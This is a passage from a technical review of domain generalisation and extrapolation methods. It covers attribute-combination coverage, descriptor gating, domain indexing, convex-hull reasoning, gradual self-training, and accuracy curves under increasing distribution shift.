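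Mahajan and colleagues prove that this works for every combination that such additions and subtractions can reach, and that no method can reach others under the same assumption. Covering all combinations of m attributes with d values each requires training on at least m(d − 1) + 1 combinations, which is three for the birds. If the training combinations are chosen at random and d is large, 2c(md + d log d) are enough with a probability above 1 − 1/c. Three attributes with 100 values each form a million combinations. The minimum for covering them is 298, and about 15,200 random ones are enough with a probability above 90%.

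Each test of CRM left one group out of the training data. The table gives the accuracy in the worst group, averaged over these tests. Logit correction is an existing method that adjusts a classifier's scores for how common each group is.

| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO | Logit correction | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 43.0% | 42.3% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Celebrity faces | 39.0% | 67.8% | 57.4% | 81.8% |
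| Pairs of sentences | 7.5% | 34.3% | 54.3% | 58.7% |
| Online comments | 55.9% | 61.6% | 65.7% | 67.9% |

CRM's lead on the faces grew from 14 to 28.9 points when the researchers used five attributes instead of two. The calculated corrections were essential, because accuracy on the birds fell to 55.7% with only the corrections from training. On a dataset with 360 groups, CRM's lead of 3.6 points was smaller than its standard error. The method also requires every training example to be labelled with every attribute, and the attributes must be categories. A developer with continuous descriptors would have to divide them into ranges, which discards the distances between values.

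Additivity rules out the term 20ab. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Multi-dimensional domain generalization with low-rank structures*, use a weaker assumption that allows some interactions. The angles in the example show the idea:

| | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0° | 15° | 30° |
| a = 0.5 | 15° | 35° | 55° |
| a = 1 | 30° | 55° | no data |

In the first two columns, the bottom entry is twice the middle one minus the top one. The same rule gives 2 × 55° − 30° = 80° for the last column, which is correct, whereas adding the separate effects of a and b gives 60°. The rule works because the complete table has rank 2, so two of its rows determine the others.

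Li and Zhang apply this reasoning to the coefficients of linear regressions, with any fixed number of factors. The developer needs data for a complete block of combinations that has the same rank as the whole table. The developer also needs data for every value of each factor, combined with some values of the other factors. In simulations with 64 groups, where the coefficients had low rank by design, the method estimated the coefficients of unseen groups more accurately than separate regressions that used 300 observations from each of those groups.

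The method also did well on real census data. Li and Zhang predicted people's level of education in groups defined by ethnicity and either gender or marital status, and held out the two smallest groups each time. Without any data from these groups, the method predicted better than regressions fitted to the groups themselves, which had between 46 and 119 members.

Developers can test part of the assumption by checking whether the rank rises when they add the remaining values of a factor. If it does, the method is unsuitable. If it doesn't, the missing entries may still not follow the pattern, because the other eight entries would be the same even if the true angle in the empty corner were 90°.

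Similar ideas work in neural networks. *Multilinear Latent Conditioning for Generating Unseen Attribute Combinations* (2020) describes an image generator that was trained without 9 of 30 attribute combinations and could still produce them with no significant loss of accuracy.

### Coordinates that mix several factors

Suppose next that only a matters and the angle is 30a², with a and b measured from their averages so that they can be negative. The developer has records of s = a + b and t = a − b instead of the factors themselves. These records lose no information, because a = (s + t)/2. But in terms of s and t, the angle is

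7.5s² + 15st + 7.5t²,

which contains an interaction although only one factor has any effect. A developer who learns the separate effects of s and t and adds them up predicts 15° at s = t = 1. The correct angle is 30°, so the prediction misclassifies 8.3% of the points.

Mixing can also remove an interaction. The earlier rule 30a + 30b + 20ab becomes 30s + 5s² − 5t², which is a sum of separate effects of s and t. An assumption such as additivity may therefore hold in one set of coordinates and fail in another that contains the same information.

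One remedy is to try to learn a disentangled representation, usually from unlabelled data, in which each coordinate follows a single underlying factor. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that doing this without labels is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many reversible transformations mix all the factors but leave their joint distribution unchanged. A process that generates images from the mixed factors can therefore produce exactly the same images, equally often, as one that uses the original factors.

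For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, then so are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Someone who sees only the images cannot tell which pair generated them.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they could not tell which models were well disentangled without knowing the true factors. They found no evidence that disentangled representations reduced the number of labelled examples needed for later tasks.

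The theorem does not rule out methods that use more information, such as labels, recorded descriptors or data from several domains. Jiang and colleagues use differences between domains. They assume that the style factors are uncorrelated within each domain and that their variances change differently between domains. Suppose z₁ and z₂ both have variance 1 in one domain, but variances of 1 and 4 in a second. The mixed pair above is uncorrelated in the first domain but has a covariance of −1.5 in the second. If the mixing is linear, only the original factors are uncorrelated in both domains, so a method can recover them up to their order and scale. If all the variances changed in proportion, the ambiguity would remain.

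Prediction may not require the original factors, a and b. A flexible model can learn the effect of s and t directly if it is trained on enough domains. Recovering a and b is mainly useful when there are few domains and the developer needs a simple rule to predict what happens in unseen conditions.

### Switching off useless descriptors

Developers often collect every descriptor they can find, including some that have no effect. Cai and colleagues deal with these by adding a gate to their method for moving a model's parameters between domains. For a known domain with descriptor zᵢ, the gate is

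m(zᵢ) = sigmoid(Wzᵢ) ⊙ w,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, the sigmoid function turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and training sets the matrix W and the vector w. The method then multiplies the descriptors of both the known domain and the target by m(zᵢ). If the two differ by (0.5, −0.2, 3) and the gate is (0.9, 0.8, 0.01), the difference becomes (0.45, −0.16, 0.03), so the third descriptor hardly influences the new model.

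Cai and colleagues tested the gate on the interlocking crescents, whose domains differ in scale and rotation. They added as many as five random-noise descriptors to the two real ones. Without the gate, the error rose above 30% at the highest noise level, almost as high as ERM's. The gate kept the error much more stable.

In a second test, they replaced the two descriptors with a larger number of random combinations of them. The error stayed below 10% with or without the gate, although the gate made it slightly lower and steadier. They suggest that the gate partly recovers the original factors. But a gate can only rescale each coordinate, so it cannot separate factors mixed within one. The other networks in the method probably do most of the separating.

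The gate also doesn't correct the choice of the nearest training domain, because the published algorithm makes that choice by ordinary distance before it applies the gate. If five noise descriptors each vary as much as each of the two real ones, they account for five sevenths of the average squared distance, and the "nearest" domain may have quite a different scale and rotation.

On natural data, whether descriptors help at all can depend on the gate. The table compares the full method with versions that lack the gate or the local charts, which the next part explains.

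| Version | Satellite images, error | Traffic, mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 35.9% | 15.1 |
| Without the gate | 42.8% | 16.3 |
| Without local charts | 36.8% | 16.1 |
| ERM (no descriptors) | 37.1% | 16.4 |

For the satellite images, each domain is a country and the descriptors are seasonal averages of temperature, rainfall, humidity and sunshine. Without the gate, the method did 5.7 percentage points worse than ERM, which ignores the climate. With only 50 training countries, a flexible method can easily find chance relations between the climate and the best model. Giving an ordinary network the descriptors as extra inputs also raised the error slightly, to 38.1%. For scientific documents, doing so raised the error from 35.6% to 38.1%. Developers should therefore always compare a method that uses descriptors with one that does not.

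### When a factor is missing

With enough training domains, a method can learn to ignore an irrelevant descriptor, because the useful information is still there. A small error in measuring a relevant factor does limited harm. If the rule sets the angle to 30a + 30b degrees, recording a as 0.9 instead of 1 shifts the angle by 3° and misclassifies 1.7% of the points.

More domains cannot make up for a missing factor. Suppose the developer records a but not b, and b is 0 in half of the domains and 1 in the other half, whatever the value of a. Two domains with the same recorded descriptor can then need lines 30° apart. Their labels differ on 16.7% of the points, and on each of these a model given only a must be wrong in one of the two domains. Its average error across the two is therefore at least 8.3%, even with unlimited data. The best possible model is a compromise between those that fit b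 = 0 and b = 1.

The damage is harder to notice when the missing factor varies with a recorded one. If b = a in all the training domains, the rule 60a makes no errors in any of them, and a appears to be a complete descriptor. The rule fails only in domains that break the pattern, such as a = 1 and b = 0, where it misclassifies 16.7% of the points, as before. This time, however, adding such domains to the training set would reveal the problem but not solve it, because the developer would also have to start recording b.

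Cai and colleagues try to reduce the harm with local charts, a term from geometry for maps that each cover a small part of a surface. For each training domain they find the k nearest others,

N(zᵢ) = {zⱼ : zⱼ is one of the k nearest neighbours of zᵢ},

and train the method to move parameters only between neighbours:

θ(zⱼ) = T(θ(zᵢ), zᵢ, zⱼ) for zⱼ in N(zᵢ),

where T is the transport operator. Between 5 and 10 neighbours worked well on the crescents, while very small numbers did worse.

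Local charts can help if the missing factor is nearly constant among neighbours. Suppose b is 0 in all domains with a below 0.5 and 1 in all the others. The correct angle is then 30a on one side and 30a + 30 on the other. A separate rule for each side fits these angles, although no single straight line does. If b varies at random among domains with the same a, the correct angle also differs between neighbours, and local charts cannot lower the 8.3% minimum.

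To test the charts, Cai and colleagues spread the two factors of the crescents over eight descriptors, then removed one to seven of them. The version without charts failed once important information was gone, while the error of the version with charts rose gradually.

The test is less severe than it sounds. If the eight descriptors are random linear combinations of the two factors, any two of them normally determine both. For example, 2a + b and a + 2b give a and b exactly. The factors then become unrecoverable only when the seventh descriptor is removed. Before that, the main difficulty is probably that the remaining combinations may be nearly the same, so that most of the information lies in small differences between them. The results are therefore encouraging for descriptors that mix the factors, but they provide little evidence about factors that nobody recorded. On the satellite images,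 where important factors are probably missing, the charts lowered the error by only 0.9 points.

### Inferring descriptors from the data

If nobody recorded a factor, its traces may still be visible in the inputs. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Indexing Variational Bayes*, infer a descriptor for each domain, which they call a domain index, from such traces. Their method, VDI, works as follows:

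1. A network summarises each example in a few numbers that describe its domain-specific features.
2. The method measures how far apart the domains are by comparing their sets of summaries with the earth mover's distance, another name for the Wasserstein distance.
3. It places the domains on a map so that the distances between them match these measurements as closely as possible. A further network turns each position into the domain's index.
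4. A predictor uses an encoding of each example from which adversarial training has removed information about the domain, as in DANN.

VDI beat other methods by a wide margin on artificial data and by smaller margins on real data. On a dataset of 30 domains arranged along a circle, it classified 94.3% of the target examples correctly, compared with 60.1% for the best competitor. Trained on northern US states, it predicted temperatures in 24 southern ones with a mean squared error of 3.16, compared with 3.82 for the best competitor and 4.56 without adaptation. It recognised types of car from new viewpoints and model years with 43.9% accuracy, 1.1 points above the next-best method.

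The indices that VDI inferred for the US states correlated strongly with latitude and longitude, which it had not received. But rotating or reflecting a map does not change the distances on it, so indices based only on distances may mix latitude and longitude in each coordinate. VDI therefore recovers which domains are similar, but does not necessarily separate the factors that make them similar.

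Xu and colleagues' formal definition of an index is also weak, since their proof satisfies it with a trivial index unrelated to the data. The training procedure is stricter because it also removes the domain's identity from the encoding, which pushes that information into the index.

In *Bayesian Domain Adaptation with Gaussian Mixture Domain-Indexing*, Ling, Li and colleagues (2024) later allowed the indices to form several clusters and reduced the error for the southern states from 3.16 to 2.49. This method and the earlier one require each example to be labelled with its domain. *Hierarchical Variational Auto-Encoding for Unsupervised Domain Generalization* (2021) drops this requirement and treats the domain structure as a continuous hidden variable.

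VDI and its successor are domain adaptation methods, so they also need unlabelled data from the target. The target's recorded descriptor alone gives no information about an unrecorded factor unless the two are related. Cai and colleagues suggest adding a network that estimates missing descriptors from the inputs, but this would also need inputs from the target before it could choose a model.

Even unlimited unlabelled data may not be enough. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) gives a simple example in which the label Y has variance θ_Y and the input is X = Y + noise, with noise of variance θ_X. Both are normally distributed with mean zero. The inputs reveal only the sum θ_Y + θ_X, while the best prediction of Y is

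X · θ_Y / (θ_Y + θ_X).

If the inputs have variance 4, the right multiplier is 0.75 when θ_Y = 3 and θ_X = 1, but 0.25 when θ_Y = 1 and θ_X = 3, even though the unlabelled data look identical in both cases.

Knowing how the two variances usually behave can narrow the possibilities. The example assumes they follow gamma distributions, with means of 3 for θ_Y and 1.5 for θ_X. The multiplier then has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.20, whatever the input variance. A developer could estimate such distributions from earlier labelled domains, but to find the multiplier for a particular target, they would need some labels from it or a descriptor that distinguishes the two variances.

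## How many domains are needed and how far a model reaches beyond them

Even complete and accurate descriptors help little if the training domains are too few or poorly placed. The number of domains needed depends on how many factors matter, how smooth their effects are, and whether the target lies among the training domains or beyond them.

### Inside and outside the convex hull

Interpolation means predicting for a descriptor inside the convex hull of the training descriptors, and extrapolation means predicting for one outside it. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training descriptors z₁, …, z_N:

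λ₁z₁ + … + λ_N z_N, where no weight λᵢ is negative and the weights add up to 1.

With one descriptor, the hull is the range from the smallest value to the largest. With two, it is the polygon a rubber band would form around the points.

A target can lie outside the hull even if each of its descriptors is within the training range. This often happens when the training data lack a particular combination of factors. Suppose two training regions have a mean temperature of 10°C, one with 500 mm of rain and the other with 900 mm, and a third has 25°C and 700 mm. A region with 22°C and 600 mm lies outside the triangle they form, because at 22°C the triangle extends only from 660 to 740 mm.

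Whether a target lies inside the hull is only a rough guide to difficulty. If the training regions have 100 and 2,000 mm of rain, a target with 1,000 mm requires interpolation, although it may resemble neither training region. A target with 2,010 mm requires extrapolation, but has almost the same rainfall as one of them. In one of the sleep studies used to test CIDA, the model without adaptation was less accurate for ages inside the training range than for ages beyond it.

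With many descriptors, almost every new domain lies outside the hull of the training domains. Suppose a developer has 50 training domains and draws another from the same distribution. With one descriptor, the new value lies outside the training range 4% of the time. With two descriptors spread evenly over a square, the new domain lies outside the hull about 20% of the time. For d descriptors spread evenly over a ball, the hull of N points contains at most N/2^d of the ball's volume, wherever the points are. This is because N smaller balls, each with at most half the original's diameter, cover the hull. The hull of 50 domains therefore fills at most 5% of the ball in 10 dimensions and 0.005% in 20.

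Real descriptors usually vary together, so ten of them may behave more like two or three. Even so, a new domain's distance from the nearest training domains, together with how fast the data change, is usually more informative than whether it lies inside the convex hull of the training domains.

### Counting the domains

Suppose each of d descriptors runs from 0 to 1, and the developer wants a training domain in every cell of width 0.2. This takes 5^d domains:

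| Number of descriptors | Domains needed | Largest possible distance within a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 125 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 0.63 |

The last column shows that, for the same cell width, the earlier risk bound also becomes looser as the number of descriptors grows. With L = 0.5, a model's risk can change by up to 0.14 within a cell for two descriptors and by up to 0.32 for ten.

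Developers rarely choose their domains freely, and randomly drawn domains leave gaps. With two descriptors, on average, 50 random domains leave about three of the 25 cells empty, and it takes about 95 domains to fill every cell.

Smoothness reduces the number of domains needed in two ways. If the data change slowly enough for cells of width 0.5, ten descriptors require 1,024 domains instead of nearly ten million. If the parameter field is smooth, a method can also combine neighbouring models. With the ten training lines of the earlier example, this cut the average error from 2.8% to 0.01%. The error from using the nearest model shrinks in proportion to the spacing between domains, whereas the error from interpolating between models can shrink with the square of the spacing. With three descriptors, reducing the error to a hundredth therefore takes about a million times as many domains when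 using the nearest model, and about a thousand times as many when interpolating.

Assumptions about how the factors act can reduce the number of domains needed even further. The next table gives the minimum number for ten descriptors with five levels each, if the developer knows exactly the right model for every training domain.

| Assumption | Domains needed |
|---|---|
| None about how the factors combine | 9,765,625 |
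| Factors interact only in pairs | 761 |
| Effects add up | 41 |
| Only two factors matter, and the developer knows which | 25 |
| Effects add up and each follows a straight line | 11 |

The figure of 41 follows from the formula that Mahajan and colleagues proved for combinations of attributes. Testing whether the effects are additive requires additional domains.

### How the error falls on the crescents

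Cai and colleagues measured how many domains NeuralLio needs on the interlocking crescents. They varied the number of training domains from 5 to 100 and tested on the same grid of descriptors each time. The error was below 10% with 20 training domains, below 5% with more than 50, and close to zero with 80.

Twenty random domains would leave about 11 of the 25 cells in the first table empty, so the method must fill the gaps using the regular effects of scale and rotation. The conditions were favourable, with two exact descriptors and 1,000 labelled points per domain. The curve covers only NeuralLio, so it does not show how many more domains a simpler method would need. Computing time grew only linearly between 10 and 1,000 domains, which suggests that collecting labelled domains will usually be the harder part.

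Most of the other experiments in the paper also test whether a method can fill gaps. Cai and colleagues split the crescents, the digits, the countries in the satellite data and the publishers in the document data at random, training on 50 of 96 countries and 40 of 83 publishers. A random split puts some test domains outside the hull, but it does not test performance when every target is wetter or poorer than the training regions. Only the yearbook experiment tests performance on later years, using the first 28 of 40 sampled years for training and the rest for testing. For traffic, they trained on 100 of 1,024 areas of Beijing and do not describe the choice as random.

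### Why smoothness is not enough outside the data

Training domains on several sides limit what a smooth function can do inside their hull, but these limits soon become loose outside it. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) uses Taylor's theorem to bound a differentiable function beyond the data. For example, suppose a function has value 10 and slope 2 at the edge of the data, and its slope changes by at most 4 per unit. Its value must be between 10.5 and 11.5 half a unit further on, but it can be anywhere between 6 and 22 two units further on. Even these bounds require a limit on the curvature in a region where the developer has no data.

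Neural networks do not remove this uncertainty. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, point out that two networks with only two layers can agree on all the training inputs and behave very differently elsewhere. Suppose a network predicts how far a cannon shoots and the training speeds go up to 60. Adding the term

c · max(0, speed − 60)

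changes none of its predictions on the training data. At a speed of 65 it changes the prediction by 5c, and c can be any number.

Training favours some ways of extending a function beyond the data over others, but not necessarily the right ones. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* shows that ReLU networks quickly become linear along any direction from the origin. If a network learns x² up to x = 1 and continues in a straight line at the same slope, it predicts 5 at x = 3 instead of 9. These networks can learn to extrapolate a linear function if the training data are diverse enough.

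*Engression* (2023) describes the theory of extrapolation for nonlinear models as quite limited. Existing positive results assume a particular form for the function or a particular relation between the training and test domains.

### New combinations of familiar values

Dong and Ma's own theorem covers models that add up separate effects:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d).

Each fᵢ can be any function of its feature, including a nonlinear one. Each feature must have the same distribution in training and testing, but the features may occur in different combinations. For example, a model that predicts lightning from rainfall and temperature might be trained on data from the US west coast, where rain comes in the cold season, and tested on the east coast, where this pattern is weaker.

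If every pair of features has a two-dimensional normal distribution, and if the model class contains the true function, then

test error ≤ (d / λ_min) × training error.

Both errors are mean squared errors, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' correlation matrix in training. For two features with correlation ρ, the factor is 2/(1 − |ρ|), which is 4 for a correlation of 0.5 and 200 for a correlation of 0.99. When the correlation is perfect, there is no bound because the two effects are indistinguishable in the data.

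For categorical variables, the theorem requires that chains of shared values connect all the training combinations. If every training region is either dry and poor or wet and rich, the two groups share no value and the theorem does not apply. Adding dry, rich regions connects the two groups, and the model can then extrapolate to wet, poor regions.

The theorem concerns a model's inputs, but a developer could treat a descriptor as an input. The descriptor could then only raise or lower the prediction, so it could not rotate a line. A further version allows interactions within each of two groups of features, so a descriptor could change the effect of the inputs in its own group, but it requires the joint distribution of each group to stay the same. Neither version covers a region with more rain than any in training. A developer with unlabelled target data can check the distributions of the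 features, but not whether the effects remain additive in combinations that have no labels.

### Familiar steps from familiar points

Ousherovitch and Wang's way of predicting from an anchor and a shift extends an earlier method for single inputs. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, write an input x outside the training range as a training input x′ (the anchor) plus a difference Δ. Their model predicts

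h(x) = f(Δ) · g(x′),

where f and g are networks that each output a list of numbers, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

Netanyahu and colleagues prove a bound under three conditions. The training data must cover enough combinations of anchors and differences, which a constant κ measures. The true function must have the form above, with values no larger than M. And the true f and g must vary in every direction on the part of the data that links the other parts, with a strength of at least σ². If the mean squared training error is also small enough, then

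test error ≤ κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴) × training error.

By definition, κ is at least 3. With κ = 3 and M = σ = 1, the factor is 585, so a training error of 0.0001 guarantees only that the test error is below 0.06. Nobody can check from the training data whether the product form also holds outside them.

The method also cannot reach further beyond the training range than the largest difference between two training conditions. If the training speeds run from 30 to 60, that difference is 30, so the method can reach speeds up to 90. In experiments by Netanyahu and colleagues, predictions were likewise accurate up to about one width of the training range beyond its edge. Going further takes several steps in a row, as in Ousherovitch and Wang's method.

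The method extrapolated periodic functions well and polynomials much less well. The form of the function can't be the whole explanation, because polynomials fit the product form too. For example,

(x′ + Δ)² = x′² + 2x′Δ + Δ²

is a sum of three products. A suitable form therefore does not guarantee that training will find it.

In the experiment closest to continuous domain generalisation, a simulated robot hit a ball so that it rolled to a target. The policy received the ball's mass, which was between 60 and 130 in training and between 5 and 15 in testing. The average final error was 0.149 for the method, 0.469 for an ordinary network and 0.105 for the expert that provided the demonstrations. A network that received the same anchors and differences but lacked the product form had an error of 0.495, so the product form clearly mattered. Structure does not always help, however, as a linear model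 did just as well as the method when the robot only had to reach a goal.

### Mixtures of the training domains

The hull can also consist of distributions instead of descriptors. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) defines interpolation as mixing the training distributions in any proportions. For extrapolation, the weights still add up to 1 but may be slightly negative, an idea taken from the V-REx paper. These definitions can give different results from those based on descriptors. For example, the descriptor of a domain of images rotated by 45° is halfway between those of domains rotated by 0° and 90°, but the 45° domain is not a mixture of the other two, because neither contains images rotated by 45°.

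Rosenfeld and colleagues study a game with T rounds. In each round, a player chooses a model, and an opponent then chooses weights for the training distributions. The player's loss is the model's risk under the weighted combination of those distributions. The player's regret is the total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight.

If the opponent can only choose mixtures, the lowest regret a player can guarantee over T rounds grows in proportion to log T. ERM on the domains seen so far achieves this rate, and no other method can guarantee slower growth. If negative weights are allowed and the opponent reacts to the player, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret per round falls to zero. If the opponent must fix all the weights in advance, the regret grows at least as fast as √T. A noisy version of ERM reaches this rate, but only if it can solve optimisation problems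 that are intractable in the worst case. Ignoring constants, the average regret after 10,000 rounds is about 0.001 for mixtures and 0.01 for negative weights fixed in advance.

Negative weights make the problem hard because they can turn a simple risk function upside down. For example, if the risks in two domains are β² and 4β², both are lowest at β = 0, but with weights of 1.5 and −0.5 the combined risk is −0.5β², which is highest at that point.

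These results do not show that ERM is the best method when descriptors are available. The game compares the player only with the best single model, and in the turning-line example even that model misclassifies 25% of the points. The theorems also assume strongly convex losses, which neural networks do not have. Nobody can verify whether a future domain is a weighted combination of the training domains without data from it.

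### Domains as a random sample

Another branch of theory treats domains as examples. In classical learning theory, the gap between a model's risk and its average training loss depends on the number of examples and on the Rademacher complexity of the model class. This measures how well models in the class can fit random labels. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, derived a bound of this type for m training domains with n examples each. The gap between the average risk over possible domains and the training loss is, with high probability, at most the sum of four terms:

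- the complexity of the model class across domains
- its average complexity within each domain
- a term proportional to √(ln(2/δ)/n), for the limited number of examples
- a term proportional to √(ln(2/δ)(C − 1)/(mK)), for the limited number of domains

The bound fails with probability at most 3δ. C limits how far any domain's distribution can be from a common reference distribution, and K is a lower limit on the curvature of the space of features. Adding examples to each domain does not reduce the last term, and halving it takes four times as many domains.

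The bound is loose. The constants in the proof give its last term a factor of 6. With δ = 0.05, C = 2 and K = 1, that term is 1.6 for 50 domains. It takes 133 domains to bring it below 1, the largest possible error rate, and about 13,300 to bring it down to 0.1. An earlier bound by Gouk and colleagues has no such separate term, but it also depends on the number of domains, through its measure of complexity.

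The theorem assumes that the training domains are independent draws from the same distribution as the target domains. This is implausible when the targets are future years, or when a model trained on rich regions with surveys is applied to poor regions without them. The theorem also requires the curvature to be positive throughout the feature space and all domains to share one labelling rule, which excludes the turning line. A developer cannot determine C without knowing every possible target.

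Wang, Bai and colleagues trained on one, two, three and six image domains, and the gap between test and training error usually shrank as the number of domains grew. The six domains were blends of the original ones, so they added no new data. In another experiment they placed the features on spheres of different sizes, and smaller spheres, which have a higher curvature, usually gave a smaller gap. But the gap can also shrink because the training error rises, so these results alone do not show that the models became more accurate.

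### Crossing a large shift in small steps

Unlabelled data from intermediate domains can help a model work on domains much further from the source than labelled data alone would allow. Kumar, Ma and Liang studied a method for this, gradual self-training, in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020). It starts with a model trained on labelled source data. The model labels the data of the next domain, a new model learns from these labels, and the process repeats until it reaches the target. The method is a form of domain adaptation because it needs unlabelled data from the intermediate and target domains.

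A variant of the turning line illustrates this. The positive points fill a 120° arc of a circle and the negative points fill the opposite 120° arc, leaving two gaps of 60°. The classifier is a line through the middle of both gaps. If both arcs turn by 20°, the old line is still inside the gaps and labels every point correctly, and the new model can then move the line back to the middle. Nine such steps turn the line by 180° without error, whereas the original model would by then mislabel every point. With a single step of 90°, the old line would mislabel half of the points.

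The gaps are essential because if the points filled the whole circle evenly, as in the original example, the unlabelled data would look the same in every domain and the line would never move. Kumar and colleagues also found that the new model must be trained on definite labels and needs regularisation, a penalty on complexity, even with unlimited data. Otherwise it can reproduce the old model.

In practice each model makes some mistakes, and the next one learns from them. Kumar and colleagues bound the growth of the loss by a factor of

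2/(1 − ρR)

per step, where ρ is the size of the shift and 1/R is the margin, the distance that separates the classes from the boundary. If each shift is half the margin, the factor is 4, and after five steps the bound is more than 1,000 times the initial loss. They also constructed a case in which the error really does grow exponentially.

Wang, Li and Zhao improved the analysis in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022). Under different assumptions, they showed that the error after T steps exceeds the initial error by at most an amount of the order of

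TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT),

up to logarithmic factors, where Δ is the average distance between neighbouring domains and n is the number of examples in each. Errors now add up instead of multiplying. The first term is the total length of the path, so dividing the same path into more steps does not increase it. The second term does grow with the number of steps, while the third shrinks, so there is a best number of steps in between. With 10,000 examples per domain, the second term is 0.1 for ten steps, ignoring constants.

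The bound is lower for shorter paths, but a developer may not have data from domains along one. In *Gradual Domain Adaptation: Theory and Algorithms* (2023), He, Wang, Li and Zhao therefore generate intermediate domains by optimal transport, which moves the source data to the target data with the least total movement. This path may differ from the one the labels follow. When the two arcs have turned by 180°, the unlabelled target data look exactly like the source data. Optimal transport on the inputs then leaves every point where it is, and the model gets every label wrong. Real data from intermediate domains would have shown the rotation.

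## Measuring performance as a shift grows stronger

The bounds on how far a model can generalise beyond its training data depend on quantities developers seldom know, such as how sharply the target function curves outside that data. Developers therefore have to test the model on shifted data. Testing at only one strength of shift can mislead them, because two models that are equally accurate in light fog may differ greatly in thick fog.

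### Severity curves

Severity is the strength of one kind of shift, measured relative to the unshifted data. It might be the angle of rotation, the amount of added noise or the number of years since training. A severity curve gives a model's accuracy a(s) at each severity s. The earlier risk bound limits how steeply this curve can fall, but only if the data change slowly with s.

Developers can summarise a curve in several ways:

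- The average accuracy is Σ w(s)a(s), where w(s) is the share of cases with severity s.
- The worst-case accuracy is the lowest a(s) over the severities that may occur.
- The severity limit for a required accuracy τ is the lowest severity at which a(s) falls below τ.

Suppose two models have these curves:

| Severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 60% | 30% |
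| Model B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 90% | 86% | 80% |

Testing only at severity 3 would show no difference between models A and B. With all severity levels weighted equally, A averages 78.3% accuracy and B averages 89.2%. A's worst-case accuracy is 30%, compared with 80% for B. But A is the better choice if strong shifts never occur. For example, if half of the cases are unshifted and 30%, 15% and 5% have severities 1, 2 and 3, A averages 96.9% and B averages 93.2%.

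Which model has the higher severity limit also depends on the required accuracy. Interpolating linearly between the measured points gives limits of 3.2 for A and 4.2 for B when the required accuracy is 85%, but 2.4 for A and 1 for B when it is 93%.

### Ten levels of noise

The curves of real models can cross like this. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added random noise to handwritten digits at ten levels. Each level raised the standard deviation of the noise by 0.08, on pixel values from 0 to 1. They trained models on clean digits and digits with level 1 noise, using ERM and more than 20 other algorithms. They used a small convolutional network (CNN) with 0.37 million parameters and larger networks, including ResNet-50 with 25 million.

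Each algorithm has 20 models with different settings, and the table gives the average accuracy of the three that did best at level 4. Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, spectral decoupling penalises large outputs, and CAD discourages features that identify the domain.

| Algorithm | CNN, level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | ResNet-50, level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
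| ERM | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| IRM | 78.7% | 57.6% | 38.0% | 95.7% | 82.4% | 56.6% |
| V-REx | 90.1% | 74.3% | 53.4% | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.7% | 57.7% | 35.7% | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |
| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% | 78.8% | 50.6% | 30.5% |

With ResNet-50, ERM and spectral decoupling differ by 0.4 points at level 4 and 21.7 points at level 6. With the CNN, CAD leads Mixup slightly at level 4 but trails it by more than 10 points at level 6. The network matters as much as the algorithm. At level 4, V-REx beats ERM by 12 points with the CNN but loses to it by 33 points with ResNet-50.

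Li and colleagues call the increase from level 4 to level 5 slight, but it raises the standard deviation of the noise by a quarter, from 0.32 to 0.40. A model that goes from nearly perfect to guessing over ten levels must also lose about nine points per level on average. ERM's loss of 13 points with ResNet-50 at level 5 is therefore not very surprising. The stronger evidence for brittleness is that models with almost the same score at level 4 have very different scores by level 6, although ERM's results at level 6 had a spread of nearly 15 points.

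Li and colleagues darkened photographs and made them grainy to imitate low light. On these photographs, too, the models that did best under mild shifts did worse under strong ones. Using larger networks and training on more levels of noise each narrowed the differences under strong shifts but did not remove them.

### Small details and whole shapes

Li and colleagues attribute the crossing curves to the features that models use. At level 10, ERM did worst and CAD did best, although both were highly accurate on clean digits. Heat maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction showed that the ERM model relied on small local details, while the CAD model relied more on the overall shape. ERM uses the features that best predict the label in training, even if noise easily destroys them.

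Small features are more fragile, plausibly because noise averages out less over fewer pixels. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 leaves an error of 0.2 in the average of 4 pixels, but only 0.04 in the average of 100. However, the heat maps covered only a few digits and two models.

### Training on the strongest shift

If mild and strong shifts demand different features, a developer might train on both clean data and the strongest shift, but this does not always cover the shifts between them. In tests on noisy digits, models trained on strong noise also handled milder noise well. But when digits were rotated by up to 80°, models trained on upright and strongly rotated digits could do worse at the mildest rotations than models trained only on upright ones, even though those angles lay inside the training range.

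For the low-light photographs, training on clean images and those at shift level 5 protected against weaker shifts, but training on clean images and those at level 10 reduced accuracy under weaker shifts and even on clean images.

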